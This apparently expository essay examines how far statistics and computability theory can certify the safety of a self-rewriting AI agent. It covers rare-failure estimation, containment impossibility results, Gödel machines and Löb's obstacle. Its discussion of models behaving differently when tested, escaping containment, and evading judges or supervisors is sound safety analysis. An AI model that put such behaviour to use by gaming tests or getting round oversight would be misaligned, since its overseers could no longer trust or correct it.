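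Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who worked on the formal side of the problem, objected that this mostly restated the goal. Everyone wants a system whose risk does not grow, but the inequality doesn't show how to build one. Steinhardt replied that restating the problem can suggest new approaches. For instance, an AI could take a risky action only if it expects to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

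Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from. He thought testing could provide them only if the problem was i.i.d., meaning that every case is an independent draw from the same source, because otherwise each change of context would break the guarantee. Another participant pointed out that some statistical tests do not need this assumption. Ville's inequality does not need it either, but it does require that the expected score not rise after any possible history, including histories that lead to unfamiliar situations, and someone has to show that this condition holds.

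Small errors in this assumption also add up. If the expected score can rise by up to δ at each rewrite, the bound becomes 0.01 + δT. If δ is one in a million, the bound after ten years of nightly rewrites is about 1.4%, which is still useful. After a billion rewrites it is over 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The inequality therefore shows that compounding can be avoided, but the company still needs a score it can compute and an accurate account of how rewrites change it.

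### What a clean test record shows

The simplest evidence about a rare failure is a series of tests in which it never happens. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because 5% is 1 in 20 and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts the coding agent's failure rate below about 0.6% after 500 clean tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives the bound for any confidence level as log(1/α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote the classic warning in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

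To test a rewriting procedure in this way, the company would run it repeatedly from the same starting point with new random draws and check each result for the failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a billion would take about three billion clean trials, or three for every real rewrite. To show that the total risk is below 5%, the company would need about 60 trials for every real rewrite. Ten years of nightly rewrites would therefore require more than 200,000 trials, each with a night's training, and this assumes that the procedure stays the same for all ten years.

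Steinhardt thought that Yudkowsky was underestimating statistics, since some tests allow statements with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky asked how that was possible without 10¹⁰⁰ examples. They were partly talking about different things. About 1.2 million independent tasks are enough to estimate an agent's pass rate to within one percentage point, with a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that the estimate is further off. The required number of tasks grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks. But showing that the agent fails less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries takes around 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ tests without a failure, unless the engineers know something about the structure of the problem. Yudkowsky said he would accept a statistical guarantee that strong if its assumptions were true, but he expected the assumptions to be the problem.

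Combining safeguards can help less than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose the company has two programs that look for damaged candidates, and each has caught every damaged candidate in 3,000 tests. The rule of three puts each program's failure rate below 0.1%. If they failed independently, both would miss the same candidate less than one time in a million. But they might miss the same kinds of damage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that allows for any dependence between the components. It bounds the chance that both programs miss the same candidate at about 3/6,000, or 0.05%, which is no better than the bound from 6,000 clean tests of the pair as a whole. A common cause of failure is therefore harmful when it links two safeguards, even though it helps when it links the failures of successive rewrites.

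Clean tests are also barely evidence of safety when harm is rare enough. A model that causes harm once in a million tries will pass 1,000 tests 99.9% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from a harmless model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which no clean result is informative about safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter definition of harm can help, because it counts more borderline answers and so raises the rate being measured. If the model detects that it is being tested and responds with a single strategy, combining different kinds of evidence helps even less, because all of it reflects that strategy.

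### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Researchers have recently found ways to estimate the probability of rare failures in language models from far fewer tests than the rule of three requires. These methods get more information from each test but rely on more assumptions.

A test usually records whether a model's answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model did not give one. In a large set of queries, most of the risk often comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that these top probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small set and extended it to larger sets.

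The line relates the logarithm of the number of queries to a transformed probability, −log(−log p), so the exponent of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

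Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the query-set sizes they tested. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety guarantee, but a company would still learn a good deal from such a forecast if it otherwise knew only that it had seen no failures.

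The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, and that the extreme values follow a pattern known as a Gumbel tail. The researchers checked the method on sets of queries up to a thousand times larger than the original, but did not test what happens when the source of queries changes. They note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

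Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a single query often has a small but real chance of getting a harmful answer. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

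Researchers used importance sampling to estimate the chance of rare harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sampled from that version and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful.

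Their results also support Yudkowsky's worry about changes of context. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the Llama model was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A bound for the original wording would have been useless for a user who phrased the request differently. However, the researchers could predict the worst cases among 70% of the paraphrased requests fairly well from their risk estimates for the other 30%. A sample of many wordings can therefore help predict the risk from new wordings of the same kind.

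Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces an even longer one, and so on for six steps, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Each step needs only enough samples to measure a probability of about 10%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often twelve models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations, and also measured endless repetition in ten of them. The method works without access to the weights. But the researchers drew the prompts from an artificial distribution they built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the probabilities do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

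These methods are hard to check on very rare events because the true probability is usually unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) checked them on transformers with one to four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The rare event was that a particular word or word fragment became the model's most likely output. Methods that search for prompts that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. The paper's own method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but the overestimating method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A company that wants an upper bound on its risk has reason to prefer a method that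 tends to overestimate.

All these methods estimate the risk of one fixed model. The coding agent has new weights every morning, so the company would need either evidence that the previous estimate still applies or a new estimate. The refusal experiments of Chang and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since models that shared a pre-training run refused mostly the same prompts after safety training with different seeds. But they took only 20 answers per prompt, too few to reliably detect a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 tries. The company would have to measure whether such rare failures survive a short round of fine-tuning, disappear or become common.

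## Proofs that no program can check every program

The estimates so far all came from running a system and counting what it did. The company would prefer a program that reads tonight's candidate and reports, without running it, whether the candidate will ever write outside its own directory. Mathematical results from 1936 and 1953 show that no program can do this correctly for every possible candidate. Several authors have concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI, which is a much broader claim than the results support.

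### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, a claim from 1742, is false. Running it can't show that it never stops, because a program that is still running after a year could still stop later.

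The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program will finish on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. Suppose H were such a program. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. If H answers "finishes", D goes into an endless loop, and if H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong about D.

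### From halting to "never does X"

Suppose the company had a perfect checker for the rule "this program never writes outside its own directory". Anyone could use it to solve the halting problem. Take any program P and any input *i*, and write a wrapper W that does two things:

1. Run P on *i* in a sealed environment where P cannot write any files.
2. Write a file outside the directory.

W reaches the second step only if P finishes, so W breaks the rule exactly when P finishes on *i*. A checker that judged W correctly for every P and *i* would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so a perfect checker cannot exist. P has to run in a sealed environment because it might otherwise break the rule itself and then run forever. If P searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the checker would have to settle the conjecture to judge W.

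Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property correctly in every case. The proof uses a similar wrapper, which runs P and then behaves like some program that has the property. If P never finishes, the wrapper produces no output. If a program with no output lacks the property, the wrapper therefore has the property exactly when P finishes. If a program with no output has the property, the wrapper is instead built to behave like a program without it after running P.

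In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) stresses two limits of the theorem. It rules out a checker that works for all programs, but not a correct answer about a particular one. It also doesn't cover facts about how a program is built, some of which are easy to check. For example, a checker can confirm that a candidate contains no instruction for writing files and no means of adding one, which guarantees that the candidate will never write outside its directory.

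### Programs that rewrite themselves or draw random numbers

No checker can work for every program, even if the programs never change. Self-modifying programs are no exception, because an ordinary fixed program can run one by treating its current code as data. For example, an agent could run a program P in a sealed environment and, if P finishes, replace itself with a version that writes outside its directory. A checker that could tell, for every self-modifying agent, whether any later version would write outside its directory would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

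Randomness doesn't make such a checker possible either. As Fox notes, deterministic machines can compute anything that probabilistic ones can, though more slowly. Some programs that draw random numbers ignore them, so a checker for random programs would also have to work for ordinary ones. A checker also can't estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.4 for every program. The wrapper W breaks the rule with probability 1 if P finishes and 0 if it doesn't, so such an estimate would solve the halting problem. A checker that made random draws itself would fail too. If it were right with probability 99% on every program, a deterministic program could work through its possible draws and pick the more probable answer.

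If the question covers only a program's first million steps, an engineer can estimate the chance that it breaks the rule by running it under many seeds and stopping each run after a million steps. The same method works for a claim about the next 100 nights, provided that each night's computation also has a limit.

### Predicting a smarter system's decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. His argument relies on the definition of superintelligence rather than on the halting problem. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, under which a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

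Being able to predict the system's decisions implies being equally smart only if the person has no help. Someone who runs an exact copy of the system, with the same seed and the same inputs, can find out its decisions without being any smarter. The proof therefore shows only that no unaided person can predict every decision. Such a person could still predict 999 out of 1,000, because a few better decisions may be enough to make the system smarter. The proof gives no estimate of how many decisions are unpredictable. It also doesn't involve learning or chance, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence that people had written by hand.

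Safety usually requires much less than predicting exact actions, since an invariant such as the rule about directories can hold whatever edits the agent makes. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes without knowing the steps, and that statistical prediction remains possible. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on physical processes that can be predictable on a coarser scale even when their details can only be worked out by simulating every step. He still concludes that unpredictability makes a 100% safe AI permanently impossible. That conclusion follows only if safety depends on knowing every specific action, which his proof does not show.

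### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the reduction to harm. Its wrapper runs an arbitrary program and, if that program halts, runs a procedure that harms humans, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input could contain any program, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans. It concludes that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to stop the system whenever it would harm someone and let it act otherwise.

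In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University objects that designers deal with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

This is right about Rice's theorem, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about superintelligence, because the wrapper that Alfonseca and colleagues describe is one particular program, and no checker can predict what that program will do on every input. CSER therefore adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

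Designers may not even have to give that up. The coding agent writes and runs programs, so it can run almost anything. If it runs them in an environment that can't write outside its directory, it will follow the rule whatever the programs do. The reduction requires a system that can both run any program and perform the forbidden operation. Engineers can block access to a file system, but they can't block every way of causing harm, because an agent that talks to people can harm them with ordinary text. The assumption made by Alfonseca and colleagues is therefore more plausible for harm than for a rule about files.

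Particular programs can also be very hard to analyse, even when their instructions fit on one line. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer, and a busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among those with the same number of internal states. When their paper appeared, nobody had proved which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 machines had still not been proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished the proof and confirmed the record holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

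The same theorems apply to hand-written code. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. CSER replies that engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a particular piece of code, and that formal verification has had many successes, including proofs about operating systems. Learned systems are often harder to check than hand-written ones because training selects weights that score well without producing an explanation of why they work, while programmers can choose a design that is easy to verify. Rice's theorem applies to both kinds of system, so it doesn't explain the difference.

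Some accounts of the 2021 result claim more than it proves. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a general claim, but the theorem rules out only a single algorithm that works in every case. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* treats the result as one of several proofs that complete control is impossible and, like Alfonseca and colleagues, recommends accepting a small error rate instead. That error rate has to be an average over some collection of programs, since no checker can be right more than half the time on every program. The average may not apply to a self-modifying agent, which does not draw its candidates from that collection.

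### Rejecting what the gate cannot verify

Under the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, a control strategy must let every harmless action through. The coding agent's gate doesn't have to meet this standard. It can accept only the candidates it has verified and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. The simplest such gate rejects everything, so it never lets a bad candidate through.

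For properties covered by Rice's theorem, a gate that never accepts a bad program must reject infinitely many good ones. If it rejected only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would turn it into the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

How much these rejections matter depends on the property. Suppose the gate accepts a candidate only if it writes all its files through one function, which the candidate cannot change and which refuses any path outside the directory. The gate will reject a harmless candidate that writes its files directly, but the agent can resubmit that candidate with its writes routed through the function. A harmless candidate never triggers a refusal, so the new version runs slightly slower but otherwise does the same things, and the company loses no useful behaviour.

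This works because the function can catch a violation just before it happens, but it doesn't work for every property. For example, suppose the gate must verify that a candidate finishes on every input. Any gate that never wrongly approves a candidate will exclude some useful behaviours completely, because it will reject every program that produces them.

### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building guarantees into a system's architecture. Designers would start with components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The system should also always reach a final state within a limited number of steps.

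An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. If the input has *L* bits, a property of the network's outputs is decidable, because one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. But nobody could ever complete that check even for prompts of 40 characters. At 8 bits per character, such a prompt has 320 bits, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possibilities, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

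Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A program called the judge checks each output before release and replaces any that fails with a standard output that passes. Every released output then passes the check, whatever the network has learned and whatever its random draws were. They acknowledge that it is difficult to write a judge that captures what people want.

They also claim that if a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if its running time has a fixed limit, because it can then read only a limited amount of input and there are finitely many cases to check. A guarantee that the system eventually stops on every input is not enough. For example, suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs P for *n* steps in a sealed environment, and writes outside its directory if P has finished by then. This program always stops, but finding out whether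 any *n* makes it break the rule requires knowing whether P ever finishes.

Agents make this harder because they call a language model repeatedly in a loop. Each call ends when it reaches a length limit, but the loop may not end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They mention 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number of steps, but a processor doing a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to finish, so a much lower limit would be more useful. For a rule about individual actions, the agent may not have to stop at all, as long as the judge finishes examining each action before it happens. However, a judge that looks at one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many acceptable ones.

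### Must a certified system stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no system can be both fully general and certifiably safe for good. The paper, from June 2026, represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program *x* into its successor Φ(x). For a safety property *S*, it considers the set of programs whose status stays the same after one rewrite:

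PRESERVE = {x : x has S if and only if Φ(x) has S}

The main theorem is that no program can decide for every *x* whether it belongs to this set. The theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, that a program with no output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, whether a program's successor has the same status depends only on the program's behaviour, and some programs keep their status while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

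This proof is sound, but its assumption about behaviour does not fit the coding agent well. Two incumbents with different weights could give the same answers to every prompt, yet the same fine-tuning could turn them into versions that behave differently.

Knowing that an incumbent is safe can make it easy to decide whether its successor will be, so Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that no program can decide this does not follow. In one of the paper's own examples, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewrite removes every output except the one for input 0. No successor is ever safe, so a program that always answers "no" is always right. The claim does hold for some other rewriting rules. For example, an agent might store the text of P without running it, and its successor might run P in a sealed environment and then write outside the directory. The incumbent is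 safe, but the successor's safety depends on whether P finishes.

The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is narrow rather than general. But the coding agent could change its behaviour every night for ever while every version writes its files through the same protected function. Its rewrites would never turn a safe version into an unsafe one, so the theorem would not apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewrites avoids the theorem but reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore about how much such restrictions limit a system, which computability theory can't settle. A rule about directories probably limits the agent very little, but nobody knows how to write a protected function that enforces a rule against harm.

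Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that see only finitely many of a candidate's answers and accept the candidate if those answers are all correct. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of unsafe versions that all pass. Each version answers that night's test questions correctly and all others incorrectly. Constructing the sequence requires knowing the questions in advance. If the company draws its 500 tasks at random after the candidate is final, a candidate that fails on 1% of tasks has a 0.7% chance of passing them all. Randomness helps the company here, although the test would still miss very rare failures.

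Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by a second AI does not solve the problem either, because a supervisor that can fully check a general system must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. This is plausible if the supervisor has to judge the system by its behaviour. But if the system supplies a proof with each rewrite of its code, the supervisor only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. A short program that never changes can do this, however capable the system is. The paper discusses this method, called proof-carrying code, as a form of containment. Under this method, the system must give up any safe change for which it cannot find a proof short enough to check.

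## Rewriting only after a proof: Gödel machines and agents that trust their successors

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the machine's parts and proves that, under the machine's axioms, making such a rewrite immediately is at least as good as waiting. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

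### The parts of the machine

The hardware runs in steps, from step 1 to a final step *T*. Its initial program has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. For the coding agent, this part would be the language model with its tools and fine-tuning script. The other part searches for proofs. A rewrite can replace either part or both.

Every proof starts from axioms that the designers supply. These describe:

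- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the code, meaning the contents of the memory at step 1, including the proof searcher itself;
- the environment, meaning what the designers know about how inputs depend on the machine's earlier outputs;
- the utility function, which gives a number for how well the rest of the machine's life goes, after subtracting costs such as computing time.

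The description of the code isn't circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program. The designers also include the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability.

A typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here *s* is the state of the machine at step *t*, *Env* is the state of its environment, and *r* is the reward at each step. E_μ is the expected value when the environment follows the probability distribution μ. The designers may know only that μ belongs to some set *M* of possible distributions.

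The proof searcher tries programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line only through a few built-in instructions, such as copying an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they can't produce an invalid proof. One instruction adds a theorem stating what part of the machine's memory currently contains, for example that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine can therefore use its observations in proofs, including the output of programs it has run.

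A search succeeds when a proof ends in a *target theorem*, which has the form

u(switch at step t) > u(keep searching at step t)

The two sides describe the same machine at the same moment and differ only in one bit, which decides whether it switches to the new program. After proving the theorem, the machine sets the bit and hands control to that program, which may overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher. Step *t* lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time.

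Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules out taking the first small improvement at the expense of a larger one, because the value of "keep searching" already includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the number of tasks the agent solves in its life from 1,000 to 1,050, but would prevent a second rewrite that would raise it to 1,200. If the searcher has an even chance of finding the second one soon, and can otherwise fall back on the first, continuing the search gives an expected total of about 1,125 tasks. This is more than 1,050, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now, provided its axioms are true.

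The theorem shows that a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would otherwise go on to do, not relative to the best program that exists. It also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, and consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an axiom that customers' tasks never change might not contradict any other axiom, but the machine could use it to "prove" the value of a rewrite that fails as soon as customers ask for something new.

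### Chance as an expected value

The proofs account for randomness in the environment through the expected value in *u*. The machine has to prove only that one average is higher than another, not what will happen. The proofs can account for randomness inside the machine in the same way, though Schmidhuber notes that on error-prone hardware every theorem holds only with some probability.

In principle, such a machine could also learn from data. The coding agent could record as a theorem that a candidate passed 410 of its 500 test tasks. If one of its axioms is that test tasks and future tasks are i.i.d., the agent could then use statistical theorems to estimate how well the candidate will do. The proof would contain a statistical test and rule out errors of reasoning, but its conclusion about future tasks would still depend on the i.i.d. axiom being true.

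If the axioms are true, they do guarantee that, over any number of rewrites, the machine's expected utility is at least as high as it would have been with rewriting turned off. The machine makes the last possible rewrite before step *T* only if doing so beats carrying on without it, so having that option can't lower its expected utility. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rewrite, back to the first.

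This does not directly bound the chance of any particular event. Suppose the agent earns one point per solved task and loses 100,000 points if it loses the company's archive. A rewrite that solves one more task a night for ten years gains about 3,650 points. If the rewrite also has a 1% chance of losing the archive, the expected loss is 1,000 points, so the rewrite still raises the agent's expected score. A hundred such rewrites with independent risks would have about a 63% chance of losing the archive.

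A larger penalty can turn the guarantee into a bound on how much rewriting raises the risk of losing the archive. If the agent can solve at most 100 tasks a night, it can earn at most 365,000 points in ten years. With a penalty of 36.5 million points, rewriting can add at most 365,000/36,500,000, or one percentage point, to the probability that the agent ever loses the archive. If it added more, the expected penalty would increase by more than the agent could possibly gain. But with a larger penalty, the agent will have to reject more rewrites, including any whose effect on the archive it can't work out precisely enough.

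The theorem does not cover whether the utility function is good. The machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is better by the old one's standard, so it would usually keep a badly chosen function. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

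### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some proofs are short, as in Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of not making it. It only has to show that the change will save more time over a long lifetime than it takes to make.

Finding even a short proof can take a very long time. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time, and longer programs get smaller shares. If the language has ten instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, that program's share is 1 in 10²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search may take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that this searcher has the best possible order of growth, meaning that it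 takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof-writing program, but in this example that factor is around 10²⁰.

For other rewrites, no proof exists. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time has to ignore some real improvements. One can also construct environments in which it never proves any target theorem. Engineers routinely adopt changes on evidence that falls short of proof, so Schmidhuber's reply that people can't do much either when no proof exists is only partly true.

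Learned components make such proofs harder. To prove that tonight's weights are better than last night's, the machine needs axioms about what customers will ask for and a way to reason about billions of learned parameters. If the set *M* of possible environments is large, few rewrites will be better in all of them, but shrinking *M* to make proofs easier makes it more likely to exclude the real environment. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine have replaced its proofs with statistical approximations or scores on external benchmarks.

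### Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms and unlimited time, a machine of this kind has trouble trusting its successor. Schmidhuber responds to the worry that a later rewrite might do damage by arguing that the proof for the first rewrite must already cover all the later ones it leads to. But the successor will choose those later rewrites based on its own proofs, so before approving it, the current machine has to show that what the successor proves will be true.

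Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this step in their 2013 draft paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so that the same design repeats from one generation to the next. In the simplest version, every generation uses the same axioms *T* and takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe.

Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". By reading the candidate's code, the incumbent can prove, for every action *a*,

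the candidate takes a → □Safe(a)

To accept the candidate, it needs

the candidate takes a → Safe(a)

The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), which means that if *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe. An engineer who believes the axioms would accept this. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if *T* proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then *T* also proves φ.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ. Then *T* also proves each of these lines:

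1. □L → □(□L → φ), by the definition of *L*.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), because whatever follows by logic from provable statements is provable.
3. □L → □□L, because *T* can verify its own proofs.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
6. *L*, because line 5 is exactly what *L* means.
7. □L, because line 6 is a proof of *L*.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The incumbent can therefore prove "if *T* proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that *T* already proves safe. But it needs to prove this statement for every action the candidate might take, including deleting the archive. If *T* proved the statement for that action, it would also prove that deleting the archive is safe, and the gate would be worthless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

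The incumbent could avoid the obstacle by predicting everything the candidate will do and proving each action safe, but it would then have to do all the candidate's thinking itself. A candidate is mostly worth building because it will find things the incumbent can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions, and they call this requirement the Vingean principle. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about a smarter successor this way "Vingean reflection". Both terms are named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do.

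Fallenstein and Soares show in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014) that, in one model based on formal logic, this obstacle prevents a naive agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. Switching to a faster proof searcher, as in Schmidhuber's example, may be one such rewrite. Finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine can't show in general that whatever it will prove about them is true.

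An agent that trusts its later versions too much runs into a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the coding agent must eventually install a security patch, but it doesn't matter when. Tonight's version reasons that tomorrow's version will either install the patch or put it off after proving that a later version will install it. If tonight's version trusts that proof, it concludes that it can safely wait until tomorrow. Every later version can reason the same way, so the patch is never installed.

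### Trust that runs out

One way around Löb's theorem is to give the incumbent stronger axioms than the candidate. Let *T*+1 be *T* together with the principle that everything *T* proves is true. An agent using *T*+1 can trust a successor that uses *T*, and one using *T*+2 can trust a successor that uses *T*+1. But each successor's axioms are one level weaker than its predecessor's. An agent rewritten every night for ten years would need to start at *T*+3,650, and its last version could not approve a successor that also used *T*.

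Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because each successor must have a lower level, and any descending sequence of ordinals, as mathematicians call these levels, ends after finitely many steps. The loss of strength also makes later generations worse at mathematics. For example, in one mathematical game, a hydra grows new heads whenever a player cuts one off. Arithmetic with the added trust principle can prove that every strategy eventually kills a hydra of any height, while ordinary arithmetic can prove this for each particular height but not for all heights at once.

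Suppose the test is relaxed so that the agent may take an action if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that the action passes this same relaxed test. Every action then passes, even though the rule seems to require every chain of such proofs to end in a proof of safety. Proving that an action passes is enough for it to pass, so *T* proves "if *T* proves that this action passes, then it passes". By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves that the action passes, and so it does pass.

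Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the chain of trust never ends. The first uses an endless sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., in which each trusts the next. Without a further condition, this leads to a contradiction, because T₀ can convert its own proofs into proofs in T₁ and so ends up trusting itself. They therefore let Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Each system can check this condition for any given *n* but can't prove it for all *n*, which blocks the conversion. However, T₀ then proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

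Their second construction adds a number *k* whose value the axioms don't specify. If *k* is greater than zero and the system proves φ, then φ holds with *k* reduced by one. So when the candidate proves an action safe for *k* steps, the incumbent can conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1. Since *k* can be arbitrarily large, someone outside the system can see that the guarantee covers any number of steps. The agent itself can't see this, and it isn't clear what *k* would represent in its model of the world.

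These constructions show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither gives sensible beliefs to an agent that has to act, and both apply mainly to deterministic settings. According to the abstract in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the draft paper extends the approach to partly unknown deterministic environments, but offers only "a very crude extension" to probabilistic ones. New data can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof. A successor with more data may therefore think an action unsafe that the incumbent considered almost certainly safe, or the reverse, so the incumbent can't simply carry over its earlier conclusions. The post also describes Schmidhuber's rule for switching as underspecified for agents with limited computing power.

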